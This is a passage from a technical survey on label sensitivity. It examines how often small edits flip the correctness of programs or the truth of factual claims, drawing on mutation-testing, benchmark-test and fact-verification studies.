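Hahn and colleagues estimated this for 15 tasks, with at least 150 examples for most of them. A language model again generated ten replacements for each block, and a strong model trained for the task, usually RoBERTa, labelled the results. A sentence has too many possible blocks to test them all, so they mainly tested runs of up to eight adjacent word pieces, which makes their figures underestimates. On 20 short sentences, testing every block raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59 but hardly changed the ranking of the sentences.

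Sentiment and other simple classification tasks had low values, mostly below 3. The phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" had one sensitive block and scored 0.93, while "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had three and scored 1.88. Sentences generally scored higher if they contained both positive and negative phrases.

The three most sensitive tasks asked whether one passage supports another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and which noun a pronoun refers to. The paraphrase result matters here because a neighbourhood of paraphrases is only as reliable as the judgement that two texts mean the same thing. But a similar task, judging whether two questions from Quora were duplicates, had about as low a sensitivity score as sentiment classification.

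In the example about Steve Jobs's resignation, the models found five separate places where a change could remove the support for the statement that Jobs worked for Apple. Two are in the passage, where "Chris Cook" could replace "Steve Jobs", or "the other executives" could replace "other Apple executives". The other three are in the statement, which could name "Google" instead of "Apple", say that Jobs "later" worked for Apple, or say that he "returned to" the company.

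For simple classification tasks, sensitivity rose with text length in very short sentences and then levelled off. For harder language tasks, it kept rising. A longer film review repeats its verdict, whereas a longer passage in an entailment task can contain more details that affect the answer.

Simple models performed worse on more sensitive tasks. Hahn and colleagues scored each model by the share of errors it eliminated compared with always guessing the most common label. Across tasks, this score had a correlation with sensitivity of −0.71 for a model that averages word representations and −0.82 for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. For RoBERTa, a pretrained model, the correlation was −0.05, so there was no detectable relationship. Within a sentiment task, however, RoBERTa also made more errors on the more sensitive sentences, though fewer than the simple models did.

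The high sensitivity estimates for entailment could have come from RoBERTa wrongly changing its answer when the true label stayed the same. To check this, Hahn and colleagues asked people to label the altered texts for 60 sentiment examples and 30 entailment examples. Sensitivity calculated from the human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for sentiment and 0.91 for entailment. The human-label values for entailment were somewhat lower than the original estimates, but still clearly higher than those for sentiment.

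In another check, 30 people tried to find as many separate places as possible where rewriting a text would reverse its label. They found more in the entailment examples, even though they could change only the passage and not the statement. They also found more in texts that the models rated as more sensitive.

A weak model would have given a misleading estimate. When Hahn and colleagues labelled the altered entailment texts with the two-way LSTM instead of RoBERTa, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every example. The LSTM did no better than chance and rarely changed its label. Someone who used a weak teacher's labels to check whether a neighbourhood preserves true labels could likewise find few flips, because the teacher's labels stay the same when the true labels change.

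### Why smooth learners find sensitive labels hard

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a label as having low sensitivity when the input contains redundant information, and compares this to smoothness. Many models are smooth in this sense because they average over their input. Suppose a model represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and calculates a score from the average. In a text of n words, replacing one word changes the average by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so a single word has little effect in a long text.

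Hahn and colleagues prove that the block sensitivity of such a model is at most 2L²C²k², where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scoring step, C is the maximum size of the lists of numbers, and k is the number of adjacent words the model reads together. This limit does not depend on the length of the text. The model can represent a label that depends on each of a hundred details only if its score changes very steeply.

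Each transformer layer also takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text. A later step, layer normalisation, divides a list of numbers by its spread, which can turn a small difference into a large one when the spread is tiny. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer needs either more of this amplification or larger weights to represent parity on longer inputs.

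Amplification makes the solution fragile. According to another of their theorems, if average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, then on long enough inputs even a tiny random change to the transformer's weights substantially changes its output. Training adjusts weights in small steps and tends to settle on weights where small changes do little harm, so it is unlikely to find such a solution. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, fragility rose steadily with length when the task was computing parity, but hardly at all when it was taking a majority vote or reporting the first bit.

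To test how transformers fill in missing labels, Hahn and Rofin also assigned random labels to all 1,024 strings of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had the transformers label the full set. The transformers' labels flipped less often between neighbouring strings than the true labels did, and the difference was greater with fewer training examples. A student with this tendency would treat some examples as alike even though their true labels differ.

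The tendency may be stronger early in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs first learn labellings with low sensitivity and then gradually more sensitive ones, including on two collections of film reviews. The transformers also ended training with less sensitive labellings than the LSTMs on random strings, but not on the film reviews, so it is unclear how far this difference carries over to real text.

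### What the newer results on transformers change

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than roughly the square root of the input length, so it can't compute parity. The paper also gives a four-layer transformer that can, without the impractical features of earlier constructions. Modern language models have many more layers, so if they fail to learn a sensitive rule of this kind, the obstacle is probably training rather than what transformers can represent.

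Average sensitivity is an incomplete guide to which labellings are hard for transformers. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, consider how many strings have each level of sensitivity. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with randomly chosen weights will almost certainly have many strings with zero sensitivity, so it can't represent a labelling in which every string has at least one sensitive position. This rules out both parity and labelling each string by its first bit, even though the latter has an average sensitivity of only 1. Majority vote has a higher average, but the theorem doesn't rule it out because an enormous number of its strings have zero sensitivity.

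The theorem applies to random weights and very long inputs. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers learned both majority vote and the first bit at moderate lengths, but not parity. Code correctness probably avoids this obstacle too. Most broken programs stay broken whichever character one changes, so many examples have zero sensitivity. Nearly all of these are incorrect programs, however, which leaves correct programs as rare exceptions.

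Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, studied how a model learns from neighbours whose labels may differ. They calculated each string's true label, then randomly flipped some of the string's bits, so the model saw a neighbouring string with the original string's label. Training a student on edited programs while assuming that no edit changes the label would have the same effect.

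The best prediction for an altered string is the most common label among the neighbouring strings it could have come from, weighted by how likely each one is. For parity, the right label always has the majority if each bit has less than a 50% chance of being flipped, but that majority can be very small. With 10 bits and a 10% chance of flipping each, the right label has about 55% of the weight. With 40 bits, it has only 50.007%.

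For most labellings, the vote is wrong for some strings. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules that each depended on between five and eight bits. Transformers trained on the altered strings came close to the best possible accuracy on other altered strings, but generally failed to learn the rule for the original strings. They had learned the result of the vote instead. In these tests, that result was never more sensitive than the true rule and was usually less sensitive.

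The transformers' bias toward simple rules also caused errors. Peters and colleagues constructed a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on altered strings, and the transformers learned the less sensitive one. They could learn the true rule when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward had about the right strength. The reward generally didn't help when the vote was much more accurate than the true rule on altered strings. A working program surrounded by broken variants resembles this harder case, because a vote among its neighbours would label it incorrect.

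Dividing a task into steps can make it less sensitive. To find the parity of a long string, a model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and one more bit. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to do this and found little of the earlier fragility, even with strings of about 300 bits. A student that works through a loop one pass at a time might distinguish `range(n)` from `range(n-1)` without learning a highly sensitive rule in one step.

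Sensitivity did not predict RoBERTa's performance across tasks. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that this is because large-scale pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations that are useful for many tasks. Learning a particular task would then require only a simple, insensitive rule applied to the model's internal representations. If so, two answers that differ by one edit could be far apart in those representations, and a radius that is too large when measured in edits might be usable there.

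## How often a small edit changes whether a program is correct

Almost every working program has a single edit that breaks it, so its flip distance is usually one. To estimate how many of a program's neighbours are broken, software researchers can make thousands of small edits automatically and test the results. Their estimates depend heavily on the kind of edit and on how they decide whether a program still works.

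The function `sum_first` illustrates both problems. It should add up the first n numbers in a list, where n is a whole number from zero to the length of the list. For the list 4, 7, 2, it returns 13 when n is 3 and 11 when n is 2. The table shows the effects of ten different edits.

| Edit to `sum_first` | Result for n = 3 | Result for n = 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the loop by one: `range(n-1)` | 11 | 4 | incorrect |
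| Lengthen the loop by one: `range(n+1)` | crashes | 13 | incorrect |
| Skip the first number: `range(1, n)` | 9 | 7 | incorrect |
| Start the total at one: `total = 1` | 14 | 12 | incorrect |
| Subtract instead of adding: `-=` | −13 | −11 | incorrect |
| Overwrite instead of adding: `=` | 2 | 7 | incorrect |
| Read the previous position: `numbers[i-1]` | 13 | 6 | incorrect |
| Write out the starting point: `range(0, n)` | 13 | 11 | correct |
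| Write out the sum: `total = total + numbers[i]` | 13 | 11 | correct |
| Rename `total` to `result` throughout | 13 | 11 | correct |

Seven of the ten edits flip the label, though a different selection would give a different proportion. The version with `numbers[i-1]` is the hardest to catch. Python treats position −1 as the end of the list, so this version adds the last number instead of the nth. When n is 3 those are the same number, so anyone who tested only that case would get the right total and label the program correct.

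### Copying, deleting and swapping statements

*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2014) measured how often random edits leave a program working. The study used 22 programs: four sorting algorithms, four from a benchmark collection created at Siemens, and 14 everyday programs, such as the search tool grep. Together they had more than 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests.

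The researchers copied a statement to a random place, deleted a statement, or swapped two statements. They did this both in the source code and in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. They edited only code that at least one test ran, because a change anywhere else would pass automatically. If several edited source files compiled to the same assembly code, they counted them once. For each program, they made at least 200 distinct variants with each kind of edit at each level, and calculated

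mutational robustness = single-edit variants that compile and pass every test / all single-edit variants

On average, 36.8% of variants survived, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. The averages were similar for source code (33.9%) and assembly code (39.6%). Schulte and colleagues emphasise how many variants survived, since programmers tend to think of software as brittle. But the 63% that failed matter more for a student that has to treat neighbours alike. In the earlier calculation based on Lang and colleagues' theorem, with a teacher error of 10%, the guarantee became impossible once about 9% of a working program's neighbours were broken.

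Some variants may have passed only because the tests were poor, so Schulte and colleagues compared the three groups of programs. The sorting programs' tests ran every instruction, and 26.7% of the variants passed. The Siemens programs had thousands of tests each, and 29.8% of their variants passed. The everyday software's tests ran only about 38% of the statements on average, and 43.7% of its variants passed. The researchers conclude that weak tests don't fully explain the robustness, which is fair, since more than 20% of variants passed even for the best-tested programs.

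The results still depend heavily on the choice of tests. With a second set of tests, the measured robustness of the audio encoder oggenc at the assembly level rose from 22.1% to 72.3%. When the tests for bubble sort checked only that the program ran without crashing, 84.8% of variants passed.

Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 bubble-sort variants that had passed the proper tests and confirmed that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did unnecessary extra work. The other seven had changes such as a redundant condition or a missing optimisation. The twelve with different spacing count as correct because the specification asked for whitespace between the numbers without saying how much. They would be incorrect if it had required the original spacing.

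In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment, adding, deleting or replacing statements in six widely used Java libraries. Of their 180,207 variants, 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed every test. They report a pass rate of 23.9%, which counts only the variants that compiled. The rate is 13% if variants that didn't compile count as failures, as they do for Schulte and colleagues. Among variants that compiled, 52% of those with an added statement passed, compared with 22% of those with a deleted statement and 15% of those with a replaced one.

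The number of tests that ran a statement explained almost none of the variation in pass rates. Harrand and colleagues take this as a sign that some code tolerates changes, but many tests can run a statement without checking its effect. When they read dozens of surviving variants, they found that some were buggy. Other variants are hard to label. One disabled a method in the Gson library that converts data types into a form suitable for storage, and all 624 tests that ran the method still passed. Harrand and colleagues class this feature as optional, but a user who needed it would consider the program broken.

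### Long chains of working programs

If a third of edits are harmless, repeated editing can take a program far from the original while it still passes its tests. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion-sort program of 175 lines of assembly code and made random edits until they had 100 variants that passed every test. They edited those variants again, kept 100 that passed, and repeated the process 250 times. The final programs were each 250 harmless edits away from the original. New edits were also less likely to break later variants than earlier ones. This was partly because the programs had accumulated useless instructions, but the share of harmless edits still rose slightly when the researchers rejected any variant longer than the original.

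Working programs can therefore form long chains in which each differs from the next by one edit, even though most edits to any of them would break it. A neighbourhood that followed such chains could contain very different programs that all had the same label. But following a chain requires checking that the program still works after each edit. If 36.8% of edits are harmless, ten unchecked edits in a row will all be harmless only about once in 22,000 attempts. Simply increasing the neighbourhood's radius therefore adds far more broken programs than working ones.

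The checks in this experiment were also imperfect. A variant that broke something the tests didn't cover stayed in the population, so mistakes could accumulate over 250 rounds. The manual review covered only bubble-sort variants with a single edit.

### Changing an operator, a number or a boundary

Copying, deleting or swapping whole statements is a much cruder change than an off-by-one error. In `sum_first`, these edits can't turn `range(n)` into `range(n-1)`. The edits used in mutation testing are closer to an off-by-one error. Mutation testing checks a program's tests by introducing small faults, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and seeing whether the tests fail. Each altered program is called a mutant.

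Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, generated 131,308 mutants from 13 Java projects. The tests caught 67.3% and missed 11.2%. Most of the rest gave no clear result, for instance because no test ran the altered code or the program took too long. Excluding those, the tests missed 14%.

The tests missed 47% of the mutants that changed a boundary by replacing `<` with `<=`, compared with 7% of those that reversed a condition, for example by replacing `<` with `>=`. A reversed condition gives the wrong answer every time the program reaches it, whereas `i < n` and `i <= n` differ only when `i` equals `n`. If no test reaches that case, or the difference has no visible effect, the mutant passes.

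A mutant can pass because the tests are weak or because it is equivalent, meaning it always behaves like the original. No automatic method can determine which is the case for every program, so Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand, which took more than 160 hours. They called a mutant equivalent if no test that used the program normally could distinguish it from the original, ignoring speed.

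They estimated that between 1.8% and 5.2% of all mutants were equivalent, depending on the project, with a median of 3%. Around 95% to 98% of these small edits therefore changed what the program did. Of the mutants that survived in code the tests ran, only 8% to 24% were equivalent, and the rest were real changes that the tests missed. In an earlier sample of 140 mutants, Schuler and Zeller (2010) found that about 45% of undetected mutants were equivalent.

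Estimates of the overall share of mutants that are equivalent also vary. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the mutants people wrote while playing a game were equivalent.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of edits. Kushigian and colleagues point to an edit that turns `return a` into `return a++`, which increases the variable only after its last use. Edits of this kind produced about 95% of the equivalent mutants (edited programs that behave the same as the original) that an automatic tool had found in an earlier study. The effect of an edit also depends on the surrounding code. In a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one, replacing `i < 10` with `i != 10` changes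 nothing, while replacing it with `i <= 10` makes the loop run once too often.

Equivalence is also a stricter standard than correctness, since the bubble-sort variants that printed different spacing were correct but not equivalent to the original. The share of edits that preserve the label should therefore lie between the share of equivalent mutants and the share that pass the tests, if the tests don't reject correct programs. For Apache Commons Math, one of the projects that Kushigian and colleagues studied, these limits are about 3% and 17% in code that the tests ran. Between 83% and 97% of such edits would then flip the label, compared with 63% of Schulte and colleagues' statement edits.

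These edits are all artificial, but programmers make mistakes of the same size. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) describes a collection of 63,923 bugs from popular Java projects, each fixed by changing one statement in one of 16 simple ways. *TSSB-3M* (2022) collects about three million Python bugs, each also fixed by changing one statement. In *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (2021), Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues created about 1.6 million examples of boundary errors to train models to detect them, but the models had only modest success on 41 real cases.

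In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted errors in 400 Python functions, so they knew exactly how much each broken function differed from the working version. One of their edits replaced `range(n)` with `range(n+1)`. Half of the broken functions needed a change to only one token (a single name, number or symbol), and 92% needed at most two. A typical function had about 100 tokens.

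These collections show that near misses are common, but they can't show how often a small edit breaks a program. The bug collections contain only changes that developers made to fix something, and Zhu and colleagues discarded any altered function that still passed its tests.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Most of these figures rely on tests for the true label, and tests can be wrong. Passing them shows that a program works on the inputs tested, but the label "correct" means that it works on every input the request covers.

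The problem is clearest for programs written by AI models, because researchers have repeatedly added tests to collections of programming tasks and counted how many previously accepted answers then fail. The best-known early example is EvalPlus (2023), which greatly expanded the tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short tasks. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports that the added tests lowered the models' pass rates by 15–20%.

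Larger tasks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and its tests come mostly from the developers who fixed those problems. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing solutions from the 30 AI systems then ranked highest. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. *Probe to Generate* cites a higher estimate for SWE-bench Verified, that 29.6% of passing solutions behave incorrectly.

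Many of these errors result from a single detail. In one task, a program had to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The correct solution converts the password with `str()`. Twenty-five AI-written solutions omitted the conversion but passed the original test, because its password was already text. They failed when Yu and colleagues tested them with passwords that were not text.

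To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to expose them. Tests written this way can also reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. The researchers used language models to find and loosen tests that were too specific, but some of the 2,184 rejections may still be mistakes.

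Having more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same situation. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives the example of a program that should copy list B into list A. It uses `A = B` instead of `A = B[:]`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list. The program passed all 16 automatically selected tests, each with a different input, but failed four of the eight reference tests. The mistake shows only when the program copies a list, changes one of the two, and then reads the other, and none of the 16 tests included that sequence.

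A test may also trigger the mistake without checking for it. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) found that between 19% and 84% of surviving mutants, depending on the project, had already produced a wrong value that reached a test, so adding a check to that test would have caught them. Automatically written tests can be even weaker. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of such tests on average, and quality checks reduced this to 3.7%.

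Sohn and colleagues followed 10,383 mutants that the tests had missed, to see whether later versions of the tests and code would reveal them. Within a year, 3.5% were revealed, after an average of 104 days. Almost half were still undetected after a year, and developers had rewritten or deleted the code containing the rest.

Tests therefore catch badly wrong programs more reliably than near misses. A measured flip rate is likely to be too low, and the error is probably largest for boundary changes. If a test suite supplies the pseudolabels for training data, the wrong ones will be concentrated on programs that fail only in untested situations, and many neighbours of these programs will be mislabelled in the same way.

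### Why broken programs usually stay broken

The same ten edits change the label far less often if the function is already broken. If `sum_first` starts with the error `range(n-1)`, only one of the ten changes its label, compared with seven for the working version. Lengthening the loop by one repairs the function, and the other nine edits leave it incorrect, including the three that were harmless to the working version.

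A simple count explains the difference. If an edit turns a working program into a broken one, the reverse edit turns the broken one back. There are therefore exactly as many edits that repair programs as edits that break them, but they are spread over a much larger number of broken programs. If every program has the same number of possible edits and every edit is reversible, then on average

share of edits that repair a broken program = share that break a working program × (number of working programs / number of broken programs)

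If 90% of edits break a working program, and broken programs outnumber working ones by a thousand to one, only 0.09% of edits to a broken program will repair it. Most broken programs have no working neighbour, and even near misses have only a few.

Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each program that passed its ordinary tests. On average, 18.8 of the 5,000 variants repaired at least one of the five bugs, and 43 of the 55 bugs were not repaired by any variant. The share of repairs among all edits would be smaller, because these variants had already passed the ordinary tests. A variant that repaired one bug would usually still contain the other four and so remain incorrect.

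Only 3% of the repairs changed the line containing the bug, and 88% changed code more than five lines away, usually to compensate for the original mistake instead of reversing it. For instance, in the version of `sum_first` that stops one number early, the last line could return `total + numbers[n-1]`. This adds the missing number, but wrongly returns the last number in the list when n is zero.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) found that correct changes are similarly scarce for programs that repair bugs automatically by trying many possible changes. For a typical bug, at most one of the possible changes was a correct repair. Incorrect changes that still passed the tests were about ten times as common with strong tests, and 100 to 1,000 times as common with weaker ones.

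Tests are especially misleading for edits to a broken program, because few of those edits repair it. Suppose that one edit in 1,000 does, and that the tests wrongly accept 2% of the others. About 21 of the 1,000 edited programs will pass, and 20 of them will be wrong. The same tests would look much more reliable on a collection where half the programs worked.

When a student gives neighbours the same label, "incorrect" is thus more likely than "correct" to remain right after a small edit. Lang and colleagues' theorem treats the two classes separately, so its robustness condition could hold easily for broken programs while failing for working ones. A guarantee for broken programs alone would be worth little, because a student that labelled every program incorrect would never make a mistake on them.

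The flip rates can't be put directly into the theorem, because the theorem weights neighbours by how often they occur in the data, while the experiments weight them by how often a tool generates them. Many of the generated programs are ones nobody would write. A collection made up mostly of good solutions could contain many working neighbours and few broken ones. None of these studies measures what fraction of a correct answer's neighbours are also correct among the answers that people or models actually produce.

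Stable labels can still help a student correct some mistakes. Suppose a teacher misses the error in `range(n-1)` but detects when a total starts at one. It will wrongly label a program with only the first error correct, but will label a version that also contains `total = 1` incorrect. A student that gives both versions the same label may then correct the teacher's mistake. But the working function also has a neighbour with `total = 1`, so the same student may reject the working function too.

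## How changing a name, date or number changes the truth of a claim

Factual claims are as lopsided as programs, and the imbalance is easier to count because one can treat a claim as a relation with slots. "Ada Lovelace died in London in 1852" has slots for a person, a place and a year, and each could hold other values.

### Counting the changes to a claim with three slots

Suppose a claim has three slots, each with 100 possible values, and only one of the million combinations correctly answers the question. The value in each slot of the true claim can be replaced with any of 99 others, so the claim has 3 × 99 = 297 neighbours that differ from it in one slot, and all of them are false.

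The claim that Lovelace died in London in 1853 is one of these near misses, and it also has 297 neighbours. Changing the year to 1852 makes it true, and this is the only one of the 297 changes (about 0.3%) that flips the label. The other 98 changes of year leave one slot wrong, and the 198 changes of name or place leave two wrong. The 999,702 false claims that are not near misses have at least two wrong slots, so no single change can make them true.

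If the claim only has to be true and doesn't have to answer a particular question, changing the name might also correct it, because someone else may have died in London in 1853. There could then be one correction per slot, which raises the share of changes that flip the label to at most 1%.

These counts treat all values as equally common, but Lang and colleagues' theorem weights neighbours by how often they occur in the data. Suppose the true claim makes up half of the data and the 297 near misses share the other half equally. The only neighbours of the 1853 claim that occur are then the true claim and 98 claims with other wrong years, and the true claim has about 75% of their combined weight. False claims in such data are no longer surrounded mostly by other false claims. Researchers produce roughly this kind of data when they pair true claims with near misses.

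### Slots with more than one right answer

Some details in a claim can change without making it false. In "Lyon is a city in France", replacing Lyon with Marseille or Toulouse leaves the claim true, while almost any change of country makes it false. If 10 of 100 candidate cities, including Lyon, are in France, 9 of the 99 possible replacements for Lyon keep the label "true".

Replacing a name in a true statement can produce another true statement, so anyone who generates false claims automatically has to allow for this. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 true statements from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and an object. It makes four false versions of each statement by replacing the subject or the object, and draws a new replacement if the result is another fact in Wikidata. Because Wikidata is incomplete, a few of the false statements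 may be true.

How far a number can be off and still count as correct depends on the kind of quantity and on the wording. The labelling rules for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of errors in answers written by language models, require exact values for dates, competition rankings and quantities below 100. For a population or an area, an inexact figure within 10% of the true value counts as correct only if the answer says "around" or a similar word. If a town has 50,000 inhabitants, "around 46,000" is therefore correct, and deleting "around" makes it incorrect.

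Changing a range can also make a true claim false. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited the numbers in claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Where the evidence gave 25 percent, a claim remained true with "between 20 and 30 percent" but became false with "between 30 and 40 percent".

Accepting more values in one slot makes little difference if the other slots each accept only one. If 20 of the 100 years in the three-slot example were acceptable, 278 of the 297 changes to the true claim, or 94%, would still make it false. Even with 20 acceptable values in every slot, 81% of the changes would make it false.

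Claims with a threshold can stay true despite much larger changes. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, describe a Wikipedia edit that raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The edit made the claim "more than 400 confirmed cases" true, but "more than 300" would have been true both before and after it. From 444, the figure could fall by up to 43 and "more than 400" would still be true.

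### Changing the words but keeping the facts

An edit can also change a claim's wording without changing any name, date or number. The annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) allow differences in word choice, tone and emphasis, but not a changed number, a reversed comparison or a different named method. Tone is a doubtful case, because "the drug may reduce pain" needs weaker evidence to support it than "the drug reduces pain".

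Annotators working with Schuster and colleagues examined 304,671 edited Wikipedia sentences and found that the edit changed a fact in 107,056 of them, or 35%. A classifier had selected these sentences from about 200 million revisions as likely factual changes, so the share among all edits is probably much lower.

The size of an edit was a poor predictor of whether it changed the facts. One editor reversed the order of recoveries and deaths in a sentence about the pandemic, which moved several words without changing any facts. Another changed the facts by replacing a sales figure of 4.7 million with 5.264 million. A rule that treated larger edits as factual changes had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 64 out of 100. A model trained on labelled examples and given both versions of the sentence scored 83.

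Models sometimes change their answer when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across the rewritten versions for only 86.6% of the 350 questions. Most models did best on rewrites into the passive voice. The other rewrites, such as double negation, changed the logical form of the question.

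### Which edits flip the label

The table sorts some common edits by their effect on a true claim.

| Edit to a true claim | Example | Flips the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a value that has only one right answer | "died in 1852" to "died in 1853" | always |
| Negate the claim | "died in London" to "did not die in London" | always |
| Reverse a comparison | "more than 400 cases" to "fewer than 400 cases" | always |
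| Change a value that has several right answers | "Lyon is a city in France" to "Marseille is a city in France" | sometimes |
| Change an approximate number | "about 1,000 dollars" to "about 1,200 dollars" | sometimes |
| Raise a threshold | "more than 400 cases" to "more than 430 cases" | sometimes |
| Make a detail less specific | "died in 1852" to "died in the 1850s" | never |
| Write a number in words | "12 people" to "twelve people" | never |

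Some of these edits affect false claims differently from true ones. Negating a false claim makes it true. Making a detail less specific keeps a true claim true, but it can also make a false claim true. For example, changing "1853" to "the 1850s" makes the false claim "Lovelace died in 1853" true. A neighbourhood that links claims to vaguer versions would therefore preserve the label of true claims but not always of false ones. Only edits that keep the meaning exactly the same always preserve both labels.

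*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19 ways to corrupt a claim, including wrong dates, names and places, overgeneralisation, and presenting old information as current. Old information can become false without any edit, because the facts it describes have changed.

In *MedFabric* (2026), each false medical statement differs from a true one by a single token. Changes to a number or a direction, such as "higher" to "lower", were the easiest to detect, and changing "with" to "without" was the hardest. Detecting any of these changes depends on having the right source to check against, because the false statements read as naturally as the true ones.

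### Datasets built from small edits

For their contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues grouped each original test question with its edited versions, and counted a model as consistent on a group only if it answered every version correctly. A model for IMDb film reviews scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and was consistent on 77.8% of groups. The edits to DROP, a reading test that involves counting, sorting and comparing numbers, included swapping the dates of two events to reverse their order. A model's score on DROP fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 39% of groups.

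The contrast between the two tasks is consistent with Hahn and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is higher for entailment than for sentiment, although Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the models and the kinds of edit differed. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits themselves weren't the difficulty there. Gardner and colleagues didn't test people on DROP. The model scores date from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest.

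Schuster and colleagues' VitaminC dataset changes the evidence instead of the claim. For each factual Wikipedia edit, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one contradicted, and another that the new sentence supported and the old one contradicted. A claim can therefore change from supported to refuted while its wording stays the same. The dataset contains 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence from real edits and 163,180 from invented ones.

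In 2021, a model trained on an older fact-checking collection changed its verdict in 56% of the cases where a change in the evidence required it. Adding the VitaminC dataset to its training data raised this to 86%.

A model that always changed its verdict would score perfectly on that measure, so a good test also needs edits that don't change the label. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changes one premise of a logical argument and counts two kinds of error. Inertia means keeping the old answer when the right answer has changed, and over-flipping means changing the answer when the right one has stayed the same. A student that gives neighbours the same label avoids over-flipping but makes inertia errors.

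Park and colleagues show why accuracy on true claims alone is misleading. In Korean, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accepted 88% of true statements but rejected only 25% of the false ones made by swapping in a random wrong subject, because it labelled most statements true regardless of content. The study tested mostly small models, and in 59 of 80 comparisons they rejected plausible replacements at least as often as random ones. A wrong value that resembles the right one is therefore not always harder to detect.

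### Recent results with altered numbers

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) ran a test like their earlier one on newer models, giving each model a claim and the evidence needed to check it. They made some true claims false by changing a number. GPT-5.4 Pro, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, rejected 74% of these altered claims.

Two unusual edits account for most of GPT-5.4 Pro's errors. It rejected only 17% of the claims whose digits were replaced with # symbols, and 39% of those in which a percentage was made negative. A claim with a hidden number is arguably incomplete rather than false. When the edit substituted a different number or range, the model rejected between 86% and 93% of the claims.

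Further training greatly helped or hurt, depending on whether the data included altered claims. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, only on the original claims. It accepted 95.8% of unaltered true claims but rejected only 8.7% of those that an edit had made false. Its training data had contained no plausible claims with wrong numbers, so it had learned to confirm claims without comparing the numbers. When the training data also included all six kinds of edit, it rejected 97.7% of the claims made false and accepted 91.4% of those that an edit had left true. The best version, trained only on edited claims, rejected 98.7% of the false ones.

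In a separate comparison with the untrained model, training improved accuracy most for small changes. Accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, by 8.4 points when it was between 10% and 25% away, and by only 2.9 points when the change was more than 100%. A model of this size can therefore learn to tell slightly wrong numbers from correct ones, but it learned this from correct labels, which a teacher that overlooks wrong numbers could not have supplied.

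The trained model had also learned a rule that was too simple. Aarnes and Setty tested it on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which only a number in the evidence differed, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. After training on edited claims, the model got 54.5% of pairs right, down from 84.3% before. In one typical error, it accepted evidence that a film had grossed 24.9 million dollars as support for the claim that the film had grossed more than 25 million.

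The model was checking whether two numbers were roughly equal. That test works for "about 25 million dollars" but not for "more than 25 million dollars", so no single numerical radius would suit both claims. Training on VitaminC raised the score to 96.6%, and training on both kinds of edit raised it to 97.2% while keeping accuracy high on the edited claims.

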